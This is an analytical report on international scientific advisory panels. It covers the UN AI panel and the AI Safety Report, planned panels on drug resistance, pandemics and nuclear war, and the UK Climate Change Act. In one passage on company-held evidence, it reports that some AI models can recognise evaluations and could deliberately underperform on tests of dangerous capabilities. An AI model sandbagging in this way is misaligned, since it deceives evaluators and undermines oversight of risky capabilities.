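The UN panel is less like the IPCC than like the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits the committee with shaping radiation safety standards worldwide for nearly seventy years, although it has no power to set them. Governments supply it with data and read its drafts, but do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would work for AI, because radiation science changes slowly, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries belong to it.

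It also has a secure income from the UN's regular budget. The AI panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for contributions it could not have done its work without. Nothing suggests that they influenced the findings, but a panel that relies on donations may have trouble if it offends its donors.

The two AI bodies overlap more than the table shows. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

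### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without oil companies' permission, but people who study the most capable AI systems often depend on the companies that build them. Businesses produced 91% of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. AI companies decide what to test and largely design the tests. Some disclosures are compulsory, but government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share.

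The missing information includes safety test results, records of how people use the systems, and evidence of harm after release. Companies also have unreleased models. Bengio pointed out at the launch of the preliminary report that developers already use such models to write most of the code for the next generation, according to a UN transcript. Scientists who rely on published research will find it hard to judge how far this has gone, which is among the most important questions for forecasting the risk.

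One response is to bring in people from the companies. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, so Oweke doubts that the panel can be independent of the industry. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written during the UN negotiations, proposed a way to use companies' knowledge without giving them control. It would have barred anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. Companies would have had an advisory council that met the experts at least three times a year, and each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties.

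This would help the experts understand what they were reading, but it might not produce evidence they could publish. An employee who knows that a model failed a safety test may have no right to tell anyone. Pouget and colleagues suggested instead that a trusted intermediary, such as a safety institute or a non-profit organisation, collect data from several companies, remove commercial secrets and pass on the rest. Legal reporting duties could give companies a reason to be accurate, and legal protection could reassure them that honest reports would not be used against them. Ressa has similarly argued for giving official statisticians and independent evaluators access that protects users' privacy.

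All of these schemes need either the companies' consent or a law, because neither panel can require anyone to hand over documents. The IPCC cannot either, but it has less need to because most of the evidence it uses is already public. A scientific panel on AI is likely to work much better alongside laws that force developers to disclose what they know, and countries that want the panel to succeed would have to pass them.

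Even complete access would leave some questions open. The UN panel notes that models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests, and that many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models can tell when they are being evaluated and could deliberately do worse on tests for dangerous abilities. In those cases, the company itself may not know how capable its model is.

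The problem is also smaller for some subjects. Economists can study jobs without a developer's files, for example. The panel could compare a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. The worst gaps concern what the newest models can do and how they behave, and these are the source of most of the catastrophic risk.

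### Can a panel keep up?

The preliminary report itself contains evidence that assessments go out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be difficult for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On the main tiers of FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites research finding that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled every four to seven months.

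At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer within a year. Over a six-year assessment like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would multiply their length more than a thousandfold. The trend may not hold for that long, but a panel on AI could not use the IPCC's timetable. The UN panel's figures stopped in May, and Ressa said that already felt like a while ago by the launch in July.

Both bodies have responded by publishing more often. Bengio said the Safety Report's first update was needed to keep up with changes in the nine months since the first edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A second update followed less than six weeks later. The UN panel's September brief appeared about two months after the Hugging Face incident, and the IPCC has never produced anything comparable that quickly.

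Faster publication, however, leaves less time for review. According to Ressa, the panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. They described it as a starting point for wider consultation with outside experts, most of which was still to come. An IPCC volume goes through far more outside review before publication. Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released the September brief before it had been fully edited. The Safety Report's review process is more thorough but takes longer.

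A panel can be useful even if it is wrong about the latest model. Test scores may be obsolete within weeks, but other findings last longer. For example, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Developers also set their own safety thresholds, and nobody outside checks them in a standard way. A minister who read these findings in July could still have mostly relied on them in December.

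Bengio observed that a study of AI's effect on jobs can take one or two years, by which time the systems it examined are old. Both panels use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. More frequent reports ease the dilemma but do not remove it, because the research that the panels review still takes time.

### Doing without government approval

The IPCC's approval sessions are slow and sometimes weaken the text, but they make it harder for governments to disown what they have agreed to. The AI panels do without such sessions, so a government that dislikes the UN panel's findings can dismiss them as the opinions of 40 experts.

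Bengio and Ressa defended this choice at the July launch. A reporter from the news agency AFP suggested that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science 30 years ago, that this "didn't work", and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the arguments over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen them had advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. Under the UN's arrangement, the panel supplies the evidence and governments decide at the Global Dialogue what to do with it.

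This is a good reason to keep diplomats away from the text, but it does not explain why they would then pay attention to it. Pouget and colleagues thought that writing a report together was valuable in itself because officials who had spent years on it would bring the findings into other negotiations, but neither AI panel involves officials in this way.

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 countries, elected by the General Assembly, would have approved the annual report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Changing the experts' wording would also have required two-thirds, and any country on the council could have added a footnote recording its disagreement. This would have avoided the IPCC's worst problem, which is that a handful of governments can hold up all the others. It might also have been the better design because countries would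 have had a stake in the report and the footnotes would have shown who disagreed and about what. However, two-thirds of the council might have voted for a false claim that suited them, which the IPCC's authors can resist.

The American vote against the panel makes it harder to say which arrangement is best. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so its acceptance matters more than any other country's. Under an IPCC-style consensus rule, the United States could have blocked every report. Without an approval procedure, the panel can publish what it likes, but the US government has no part in the result. Approval helps only if the important governments are willing to take part, and in 2026 the United States was not.

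The panel's members are also under pressure to compromise, even without diplomats. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, none of whom has to agree with every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the members came from very different backgrounds and that the most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Much the same happens among climate scientists, whose caution seems to have contributed to low projections of sea level rise before any delegate saw the text. The preliminary report's warnings are therefore best read as the ones that almost everybody on the panel could accept.

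The panel has been fairly bold, though. Pouget and colleagues had expected a broad UN report to give too little attention to advanced AI, and much of the preliminary report does cover other topics. But the panel then devoted its first brief to loss of control, and its press release describes the traditional approach to safeguards as "unravelling", wording that 195 governments would be unlikely to approve.

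Bengio's public role creates a different problem. On 23 September, two days after the brief came out, he addressed the UN Security Council. According to the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told its members that AI companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He is entitled to say so, and he has argued that scientists should take part in public debate outside the panel. But people who disagree with his politics may find it difficult to separate his advocacy from his work as co-chair, and if they start to distrust the panel, it has no government endorsement to reassure them.

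### The argument over the definition of AI

The panel has also faced criticism for its choice of words. It defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". The writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that this leaves out the people who build them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with three earlier definitions:

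| Definition | What it includes about the people responsible |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define the system's objectives, and it is "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, revised 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit"; no mention of people or of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Designed to operate" returns; objectives remain explicit or implicit |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of people, of design or of objectives |

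Salvaggio worries that governments will copy this language. If a law treats autonomy as something a machine simply has, a company can more easily avoid blame for making the machine that way. He also believes that Bengio's concern with existential risk shaped the wording, and that warnings about powerful AI are free advertising for the companies that sell it.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, and definitions do spread. The EU took much of its own definition from the OECD. But the rest of the preliminary report makes the developers' role clear. The panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of AI's harm to public debate. The September brief is also hard to reconcile with his view of existential risk, because the panel's gravest concern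 there was current training methods, which companies choose.

A few words about who designs these systems and sets their objectives would improve the definition. An open expert review like the IPCC's might have caught the omission, since Salvaggio could have objected before publication and then read the authors' reply. The UN panel could adopt this practice for its annual reports without giving governments any control over them.

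### Have governments acted on the findings?

Governments have noticed the two bodies. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second Safety Report. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, discussed it with Bengio at the summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN panel's co-chairs answered questions from member states in New York in June, and the preliminary report went to every government on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.

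Evidence of action is much weaker. The clearest example is a 2025 conference in Singapore, where scientists from several countries used the first Safety Report as the starting point for a list of priorities for AI safety research. No government has publicly changed a law or blocked a model because of what either panel found. Bengio and colleagues note that some places have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal duties, but companies, researchers and officials had discussed those practices for years, so it would be wrong to credit the Safety Report.

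Governments can also act on AI without waiting for a panel. At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter remarked that the American government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored them only the night before. The panel's report was not yet public when the government acted. The reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, and Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's job.

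It is too early to call the UN panel a failure on these grounds. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments did not agree on the climate convention until 1992. The Safety Report's first full edition came out nearly two years ago, so its lack of visible influence on policy is more telling. But the report was meant to inform governments, and officials can become better informed without leaving a record of it.

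The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. By then governments will have had most of a year to study the first report. If they use its findings to decide, for example, what developers must disclose, the panel will have some of the influence its designers hoped for, and the disclosures will give it better evidence.

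## Scientific panels on drug resistance, pandemics and nuclear war

Supporters of scientific panels on drug resistance, pandemics and nuclear war have all looked to the IPCC, but none of the existing bodies on these subjects has government delegates approve its text line by line. The three risks also unfold at different speeds. Drug resistance builds up over decades, an outbreak can grow a thousandfold in a month, and a nuclear war could end before any panel met.

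### Drug resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites stop responding to medicines. Researchers writing in *The Lancet* in 2024 linked 4.71 million deaths in 2021 to resistant bacteria and attributed 1.14 million of them directly to resistance, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

Mark Woolhouse and colleagues argued for an intergovernmental panel in *Antimicrobial resistance in humans, livestock and the wider environment* (2015). They saw parallels with climate change, but noted that governments had evidence-based targets for cutting carbon dioxide and no similar targets for antibiotic use. People were using about 175,000 tonnes of antibiotics a year, and nobody knew whether any level of use was sustainable.

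In 2019 a UN coordination group recommended three new bodies on drug resistance, including a scientific panel. The other two were soon set up, but the panel was not. Ruckert, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Intergovernmental or fully independent?*, blame the delay on fragmented responsibilities, a lack of money and the distraction of Covid-19. In September 2024 the General Assembly's declaration on drug resistance invited the World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Organisation for Animal Health to set up an "independent panel for evidence for action" in 2025.

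Hughes and colleagues studied the IPCC to help design this panel. They invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part in interviews or group discussions. The participants included authors, secretariat staff, a bureau member, a former government delegate and two heads of technical support units. Hughes had been studying the IPCC since 2008.

Hughes and colleagues' main lesson was that the people who have to act on a report should help produce it. In the IPCC, those people are governments. For antibiotics, they also include the doctors, vets and farmers who use the drugs and the companies that make them. Hughes and colleagues left open whether the new panel should be intergovernmental.

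Paying for people from poorer countries to attend does not make them equal participants. Only half of developing countries' official contacts nominated authors for the IPCC's fourth assessment, compared with over 90% of those in developed countries. Some authors could not access the journals they were supposed to review, and others dropped out because the work took too much time. Khan, Akinyele and colleagues (2025) also stressed fair representation in *Understanding different stakeholders' priorities for an independent panel on evidence for action*, for which they consulted 60 people from health, government, universities, charities and industry.

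Hughes and colleagues point out that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministry deals with a panel. Most governments' IPCC contacts, for example, work in environment ministries, climate departments or weather services. UNEP will host the drug resistance panel's secretariat, so the panel may deal mainly with environment ministries, although health and farming ministries usually have more say over antibiotics. The other three organisations will share the technical work, which should help.

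People who have spent years inside the IPCC can explain how it works but are not the best judges of how much it has achieved. In *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, Edwards and Goh looked instead at health panels, identifying 17 and examining six in depth. They suggested that the success of the new panel on antimicrobial resistance may depend less on its structure than many people expect.

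People nevertheless argued about the panel's structure. The first draft of the founding document, known as Draft Zero, would have given the final say to a meeting of governments, as in the IPCC. The European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases (ESCMID) objected, pointing out in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the General Assembly had known about the IPCC and had asked for an independent panel instead.

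The next draft, in November 2025, dropped the meeting of governments. Thirty experts would decide the programme and the budget by consensus, and governments could suggest topics and observe. ESCMID had wanted the panel to be independent, but its joint paper with a Canadian research group (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025) then warned that such a panel might lack legitimacy and relevance to policy.

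The designers of the AI panels faced the same trade-off. Ruckert and colleagues add that a panel without government backing may run short of money.

*Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) gives the planned launch date as 10 December 2025, but the organisations launched the panel on 7 December 2026, at a ministerial conference in Abuja. They still have to choose the 30 experts, who will serve in a personal capacity. Work on setting up the secretariat in Nairobi should begin in early 2027, and UNEP hopes the panel will hold its first full meeting that year.

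The new panel keeps the IPCC's method of reviewing existing research with experts from many regions and disciplines. Unlike the IPCC, it will also propose what governments should do, according to CIDRAP's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*. It may also work faster. Ruckert and colleagues recommended "living" reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear, and Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID proposed two-year assessments in time for a UN meeting on drug resistance in 2029. Because of its late start, the panel will have little more than two years before that meeting.

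A panel can tell a health minister which measures offer the best value, but the minister still has to find the money for them. At the Abuja conference, Africa's public health agency reported that only a third of the continent's national plans on drug resistance had been costed, budgeted and monitored.

### Pandemics

Several bodies already do part of what an IPCC for pandemics would do. WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to report on whether the world was ready for a health emergency. Its members have included politicians, heads of agencies and scientists. In September 2019 they warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 emerged about three months later, so governments had little time to act on the warning, though other experts had given similar ones for years.

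The One Health High-Level Expert Panel advises the same four organisations that founded the drug resistance panel. It deals with diseases that pass between animals and people, and with the environmental changes that help them spread. The panel began work in 2021 and is now in its second term. WHO's *Second in-person meeting of the One Health High-Level Expert Panel Term II* (2026) announced a meeting in Lisbon to review its progress. A separate committee oversees WHO's emergency programme and reports to the World Health Assembly, according to WHO, but its job is not to review the science.

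Twenty-two experts at a workshop held by IPBES, the biodiversity panel, proposed a body closer to the IPCC in October 2020. Their intergovernmental council on pandemic prevention would have given governments the best evidence on emerging diseases, identified high-risk areas, estimated the economic cost of possible pandemics and pointed out gaps in research. France had also proposed an international council on human and animal health, partly inspired by the IPCC.

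The French idea led to the One Health panel, but the panel does not include governments or produce a regular global assessment. This made it much easier to create, because four organisations could appoint it without negotiating with more than 190 countries. Those organisations also became its main audience, so no government has had to attend a review of the evidence and agree to the result.

Even a full IPCC for pandemics would be too slow to guide the response to a new outbreak. If 100 people have caught a disease and the total doubles every three days, it will be 100 × 2^(t/3) after *t* days. The table also gives the figures for a disease whose case total doubles every seven days.

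| Time since the first 100 cases | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 100,000 | about 2,000 |
| 45 days, roughly what the UN's AI panel took to write its preliminary report | about 3.3 million | about 8,600 |
| 56 days, one round of IPCC review | about 42 million | about 26,000 |

No real outbreak follows the formula for long, because people change their behaviour and some become immune, but the speeds are realistic. Early estimates of the doubling time for Covid-19 in China ranged from two or three days to about a week. If cases double every three days, waiting ten days for better evidence means about ten times as many cases.

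Governments in that position need test results, hospital data and a few experts who can meet the same day. Even expert committees can be slow to agree. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and WHO did not declare one until 30 January.

Reviews become more useful a few months into a pandemic. In June 2020 a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest Covid patients. WHO published guidance on steroids in early September, after researchers had combined the results of seven trials. Eleven weeks is fast for an international review, and the guidance was still useful because millions of people had yet to fall ill. But British hospitals had started using the drug in June.

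A pandemic panel would be most useful between pandemics. It could assess which virus families most need vaccines, how well masks and ventilation work, and which kinds of preparation save lives.

Researchers still disagree about the last of these. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world, and both later had many Covid deaths. A large study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found no clear link between such rankings and infection rates, but found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for under-reported deaths and for the age of each population, and found that better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality. In a year, a panel could usefully work out why the two studies reached different results.

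### Nuclear war

In December 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/238 created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand led the proposal. In the Assembly's disarmament committee the previous month, 144 countries voted for it and 30 abstained. Only three countries voted against it, all of them nuclear-armed: France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom argued that everyone already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be.

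The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in July 2025 to assess what a nuclear war would do to the climate, health, farming and the world economy, from the first days to several decades later. They are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. The UN's last comprehensive study of the subject dates from 1988.

Like the IPCC, the experts review existing research, but they have to produce only one report and it does not need government approval, so the three countries that voted against the panel cannot delay it.

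Of the three subjects, nuclear war has the most in common with climate science, because researchers study it with many of the same models. They assume a number of nuclear explosions and estimate how much soot the burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. A climate model then calculates how much the soot would reduce sunlight, temperature and rainfall. Crop models calculate the resulting harvest losses, and researchers estimate how many people the remaining food could support.

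Xia and colleagues (2022) followed these steps in *Nature Food*. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere could leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. For a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes, they estimated more than 5 billion. Both estimates assume that countries stop trading food.

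The largest disagreement is about the soot. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to have much lasting effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other critics replied that the scientists had assumed an area with too little to burn. Nobody can test this directly, but large wildfires offer a partial check. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia rose well into the stratosphere as the sun heated it, much as the models predict for soot from burning cities.

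The effects on society are even harder to model. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices, knock out power and water systems, and damage economies far from the explosions. Climate models cannot estimate how governments and markets would behave in those conditions.

A panel could narrow several of these uncertainties, but governments' views of nuclear weapons depend less on the science than their views of antibiotics do. A forecast of global famine gives supporters of disarmament a reason to get rid of the weapons, but supporters of deterrence can accept the same forecast and argue that it makes war less likely, because no leader would want to start one.

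Both reactions have happened. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that a nuclear winter was possible, and argued that this supported its existing policies of deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to Soviet efforts to end the arms race. He faced many other pressures towards arms control, so it is hard to know how much the research mattered.

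Scientific advice has had a clearer role in nuclear policy when the question was smaller. The UN committee on atomic radiation, which Velasco and colleagues treat as the model for later panels, assessed the fallout from nuclear tests in its first two reports, published in 1958 and 1962. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Public protest and the Cuban missile crisis also contributed. Fallout was already reaching people in every country, including the three signatories, which could stop these tests without giving up any weapons.

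The new panel's report may be most useful in practice to countries without nuclear weapons, which cannot prevent a war between others but can store food and plan for cold-tolerant crops. These countries are also the most receptive audience. On 3 December 2026 IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors who oppose nuclear weapons, addressed the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.

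### Questions a panel can settle

A panel is most likely to settle a factual question when most of the evidence is public and the answer will still matter by the time the report comes out. Good examples are how many people die from drug resistance and how much a given amount of soot would affect the wheat harvest. Experts may need years to agree on the answers, but people with opposite political views can accept them.

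Further review does little good when someone withholds the evidence. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that it still could not establish how Covid-19 began. China had not provided genetic sequences from early patients or detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the work done in the city's laboratories. The group had no power to obtain this material.

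A panel also cannot settle how much risk is worth taking, or who should bear it. Tighter rules on antibiotics would slow resistance, but many people in poor countries already die because they cannot get these drugs. Experts can estimate how many lives a restriction would save and how many deaths it would cause, and in which countries. Choosing between those lives is a political decision, and the drug resistance panel will come close to making it whenever it recommends a restriction.

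## How the UK Climate Change Act tries to bind later governments

Scientific panels leave governments to decide how much risk to accept and what to do about it. If a government makes a good long-term decision, its successors may still abandon it. The UK Climate Change Act 2008 is an attempt to keep British emissions falling until 2050 whichever party is in power. It is a framework law, which means it sets goals and duties and creates institutions but leaves the choice of policies to the government of the day.

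### The target Britain missed

In its 1997 manifesto the Labour Party promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2010. No law required this, and the environment department depended on other ministries, which did not do their share. In 2006 the government admitted in a revised programme that its policies would probably achieve a cut of only 15–18%.

Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, had drafted an alternative in early 2005. They wanted legally binding limits, with five-year budgets instead of single-year goals. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), the Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the campaign in September 2006 as part of an effort to improve his party's image. A former aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembers Miliband saying that Labour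 could not be the only major party against the bill. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for it and five Conservatives voted against.

Cameron wanted independent experts to set and adjust the targets, much as a central bank sets interest rates. Labour insisted that ministers should decide, so the Act gives its experts only the power to advise.

### The machinery, section by section

| Step | Sections of the Act | What has to happen |
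|---|---|---|
| Long-term target | 1 | Ministers must ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below 1990 levels (originally 80%). |
| Five-year budgets | 4 and 8 | Ministers set each budget by 30 June in the twelfth year before it starts, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve it. |
| Advice | 9, 10 and 34 | The Climate Change Committee recommends a level. Ministers also weigh the science, technology, the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty, and must give reasons if they choose a different level. |
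| Policies | 13 and 14 | Ministers prepare policies for meeting the budgets and report them to Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. |
| Progress report | 36 | The Committee reports to Parliament by 30 June each year. |
| Duty to respond | 37 | Ministers answer the Committee's report by 15 October. |
| Final account | 18 and 19 | Ministers publish the total for each finished period and, if it is over budget, explain how they will make up the excess later. |

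The Climate Change Committee is a small group of experts with its own staff of analysts. Ministers must respond to its reports but do not have to follow its advice, and they have often ignored it, for example on airport expansion.

A statutory carbon budget caps the UK's total emissions over five years. The total matters more for warming than emissions in any one year, and the five-year period allows for a cold winter or a year with little wind. Parliament chooses the cap, so it differs from the "remaining carbon budget" that climate scientists calculate for the whole world.

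Ministers can change a budget after Parliament has approved it, but sections 21 and 22 allow this only if circumstances have changed significantly, and ministers must consult the Committee first. Section 11 requires them to limit how far they can rely on emissions cuts that the UK pays for in other countries. Under the limit they have set for the fifth budget, the UK must meet that budget through action at home.

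The Act sets no penalty for missing a budget. Campaigners can ask the High Court to review whether ministers have carried out their duties, but judges do not choose the policies. In a case about the government's aviation strategy, the judge, Lang (2025), recorded that the campaigners agreed it was for the elected government to decide the strategy's merits.

The table below shows the budgets so far. The caps are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The last column follows the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), its annual report under section 36.

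| Budget | Cap | Cut from 1990 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 25% | Met |
| Second, 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 31% | Met |
| Third, 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 37% | Met |
| Fourth, 2023–2027 | 1,950 | 51% | Well on track |
| Fifth, 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 57% | Credible policies in place |
| Sixth, 2033–2037 | 965 | 78% | About three-fifths of the cuts have credible plans or plans with only some risks |
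| Seventh, 2038–2042 | 535 | 87% | Newly approved |

The sixth and seventh carbon budgets include Britain's share of emissions from international aviation and shipping, which the earlier budgets left out. The fourth and fifth were set before the net zero target, so only just meeting them would leave the country with too much to cut in the 2030s. The Committee therefore wants the government to beat them.

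### The seventh budget, from advice to law

On 26 February 2025, the Committee published its advice, which recommended an 87% cut in emissions by 2040, the middle of the budget period. It estimated the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person per year. The estimate was well below its earlier ones, mainly because low-carbon technology had become cheaper.

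The government then had more than a year to decide. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, promised MPs an assessment of costs and benefits before they voted. The Conservatives had also wanted a draft of the policies. As prime minister in 2023, Rishi Sunak had proposed that Parliament consider the target and the plan for meeting it together. Miliband refused and said the plan would follow the vote. The Act allows this order, but MPs approved the target without knowing which policies would be used to meet it.

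On 2 June 2026 Miliband put a draft order before Parliament to limit emissions to 535 million tonnes, an average of 107 million tonnes a year, in line with the Committee's advice (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain emitted 407 million tonnes in 2025, so emissions will have to fall by almost three-quarters in about fifteen years.

The House of Lords debated the order on 23 June. Lord Moynihan, a Conservative, proposed adding a statement of regret that the order would raise energy prices, speed up the loss of industry and push emissions abroad. His amendment passed by 61 votes to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), but a statement of regret does not stop an order. Lord Deben was the only Conservative to vote against the amendment. As John Gummer, he had helped to introduce the campaigners' original bill in 2005, and he later chaired the Committee.

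The Commons approved the order the next day by 329 votes to 93. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did all six MPs from Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, according to the vote record in TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The sixth budget had passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate because a small committee of MPs dealt with it, according to ECIU's *Analysis*.

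Ministers still have to publish their policies for the seventh budget, and the Committee will check progress every year. Section 18 gives ministers until 31 May 2044, nearly eighteen years after the vote, to publish the final total.

### What makes a promise hard to break

No British Parliament can bind its successors, so a later one can repeal the Climate Change Act, including its 2050 target, by an ordinary majority.

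Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A government gains from promising emissions cuts fifteen years ahead, but the government in office then has to pay for them and may prefer not to. Companies can foresee this, and a firm that expects ministers to drop the policy will hesitate to build a heat pump factory. If nobody builds factories, the cuts become more expensive, which gives ministers a stronger reason to drop the policy. Many countries dealt with a similar problem over inflation by giving central banks control of interest rates. The Climate Change Act leaves decisions with ministers, so it has to make changing course difficult for them.

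One way the Act discourages ministers from abandoning a target is by making them do it publicly. They could let the 1997 target slip without asking Parliament, but to abandon a target under the Act they have to bring a bill or an order before Parliament and defend it. They can still neglect a target while claiming to support it, but the Committee publishes an estimate of the shortfall every June, and opposition MPs, journalists and judges can use its figures.

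The twelve-year lead time lets companies plan, but it also makes ambitious budgets politically easier to approve, because few of the ministers who approved the seventh budget will be in office when it begins in 2038. The duty to prepare policies means ministers face some of the political difficulty earlier, since a minister who has approved a demanding budget soon has to explain how to meet it.

The political scientist Matthew Lockwood doubted in 2013 that legal duties would be enough to make the Climate Change Act last. Lockwood's paper, *The political sustainability of climate policy*, drew on research into why some reforms last. Lasting reforms tend to change the institutions around them and create groups that would lose from a reversal, as state pensions do. A carbon budget creates no such group by itself, because it pays nobody. Policies made under it, such as guaranteed prices for wind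 farms, can create companies and workers with a reason to defend it, but the Act leaves those policies to ministers. On this view, the Act will last only if governments use it to create benefits that people do not want to lose.

The agreement between the parties also protected the Act, because a leader who attacked it would have been alone. David Miliband wanted Labour to avoid that position in 2006. This protection can disappear quickly, because when one large party turns against the Act, its rivals on the same side of politics risk losing voters by defending it.

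### Evidence that the Act changed decisions

The clearest test of the Act came in 2011, when George Osborne's Treasury objected to the fourth carbon budget. The cabinet accepted the budget only on condition that the government would review it in 2014. By then Osborne had said that Britain should not cut emissions faster than the rest of Europe. But the Act allowed the government to lower the budget only if circumstances had changed significantly. The Committee advised that they had not, and ministers kept the budget unchanged. The Act was not the only obstacle to lowering it, since the Liberal Democrats ran the energy department at the time and supported the budget, but it gave them a strong argument.

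The most detailed assessment is *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018), by Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan. They interviewed 33 officials, politicians, business representatives and policy experts and compared the answers with earlier research. They concluded that the Act had improved political debate, because ministers and their critics now argued from the same figures, and had helped preserve agreement on the long-term goal. They also called it a major driver of change in the power sector, where the low-carbon share of electricity rose from 20% to 45% by 2016.

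Fankhauser and colleagues were less sure about other departments. Officials had discussed the Act when making decisions on airports, shale gas and flooding, but it was unclear whether this had changed the outcome. Investors had found the Act less useful than its designers hoped, because it gave them some certainty about targets but much less about policies. A company that makes insulation, for example, needs to know whether a grant will still exist in three years, and it can't learn that from an emissions cap for 2040.

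Interviews can show how a law works inside government, but they are a poor way to measure its effect. Many of the people who know most about the Act helped to create or run it, and none of them can observe what would have happened in Britain without it. The finding that political agreement had held was true only at the time.

Comparing Britain with another country avoids part of this problem. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) used Germany, a large European economy that had no national framework law until December 2019. Between 2008 and 2019, British emissions fell by about 30% and German emissions by less than 20%. The gap is consistent with the Act having worked but does not prove it. Germany mines its own coal and in 2011 began closing nuclear power stations early, while Britain had already closed most of its coal mines and could replace coal with imported gas as well as wind. A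 fair comparison would need to account for these differences, which no statistical method can do reliably with only two countries.

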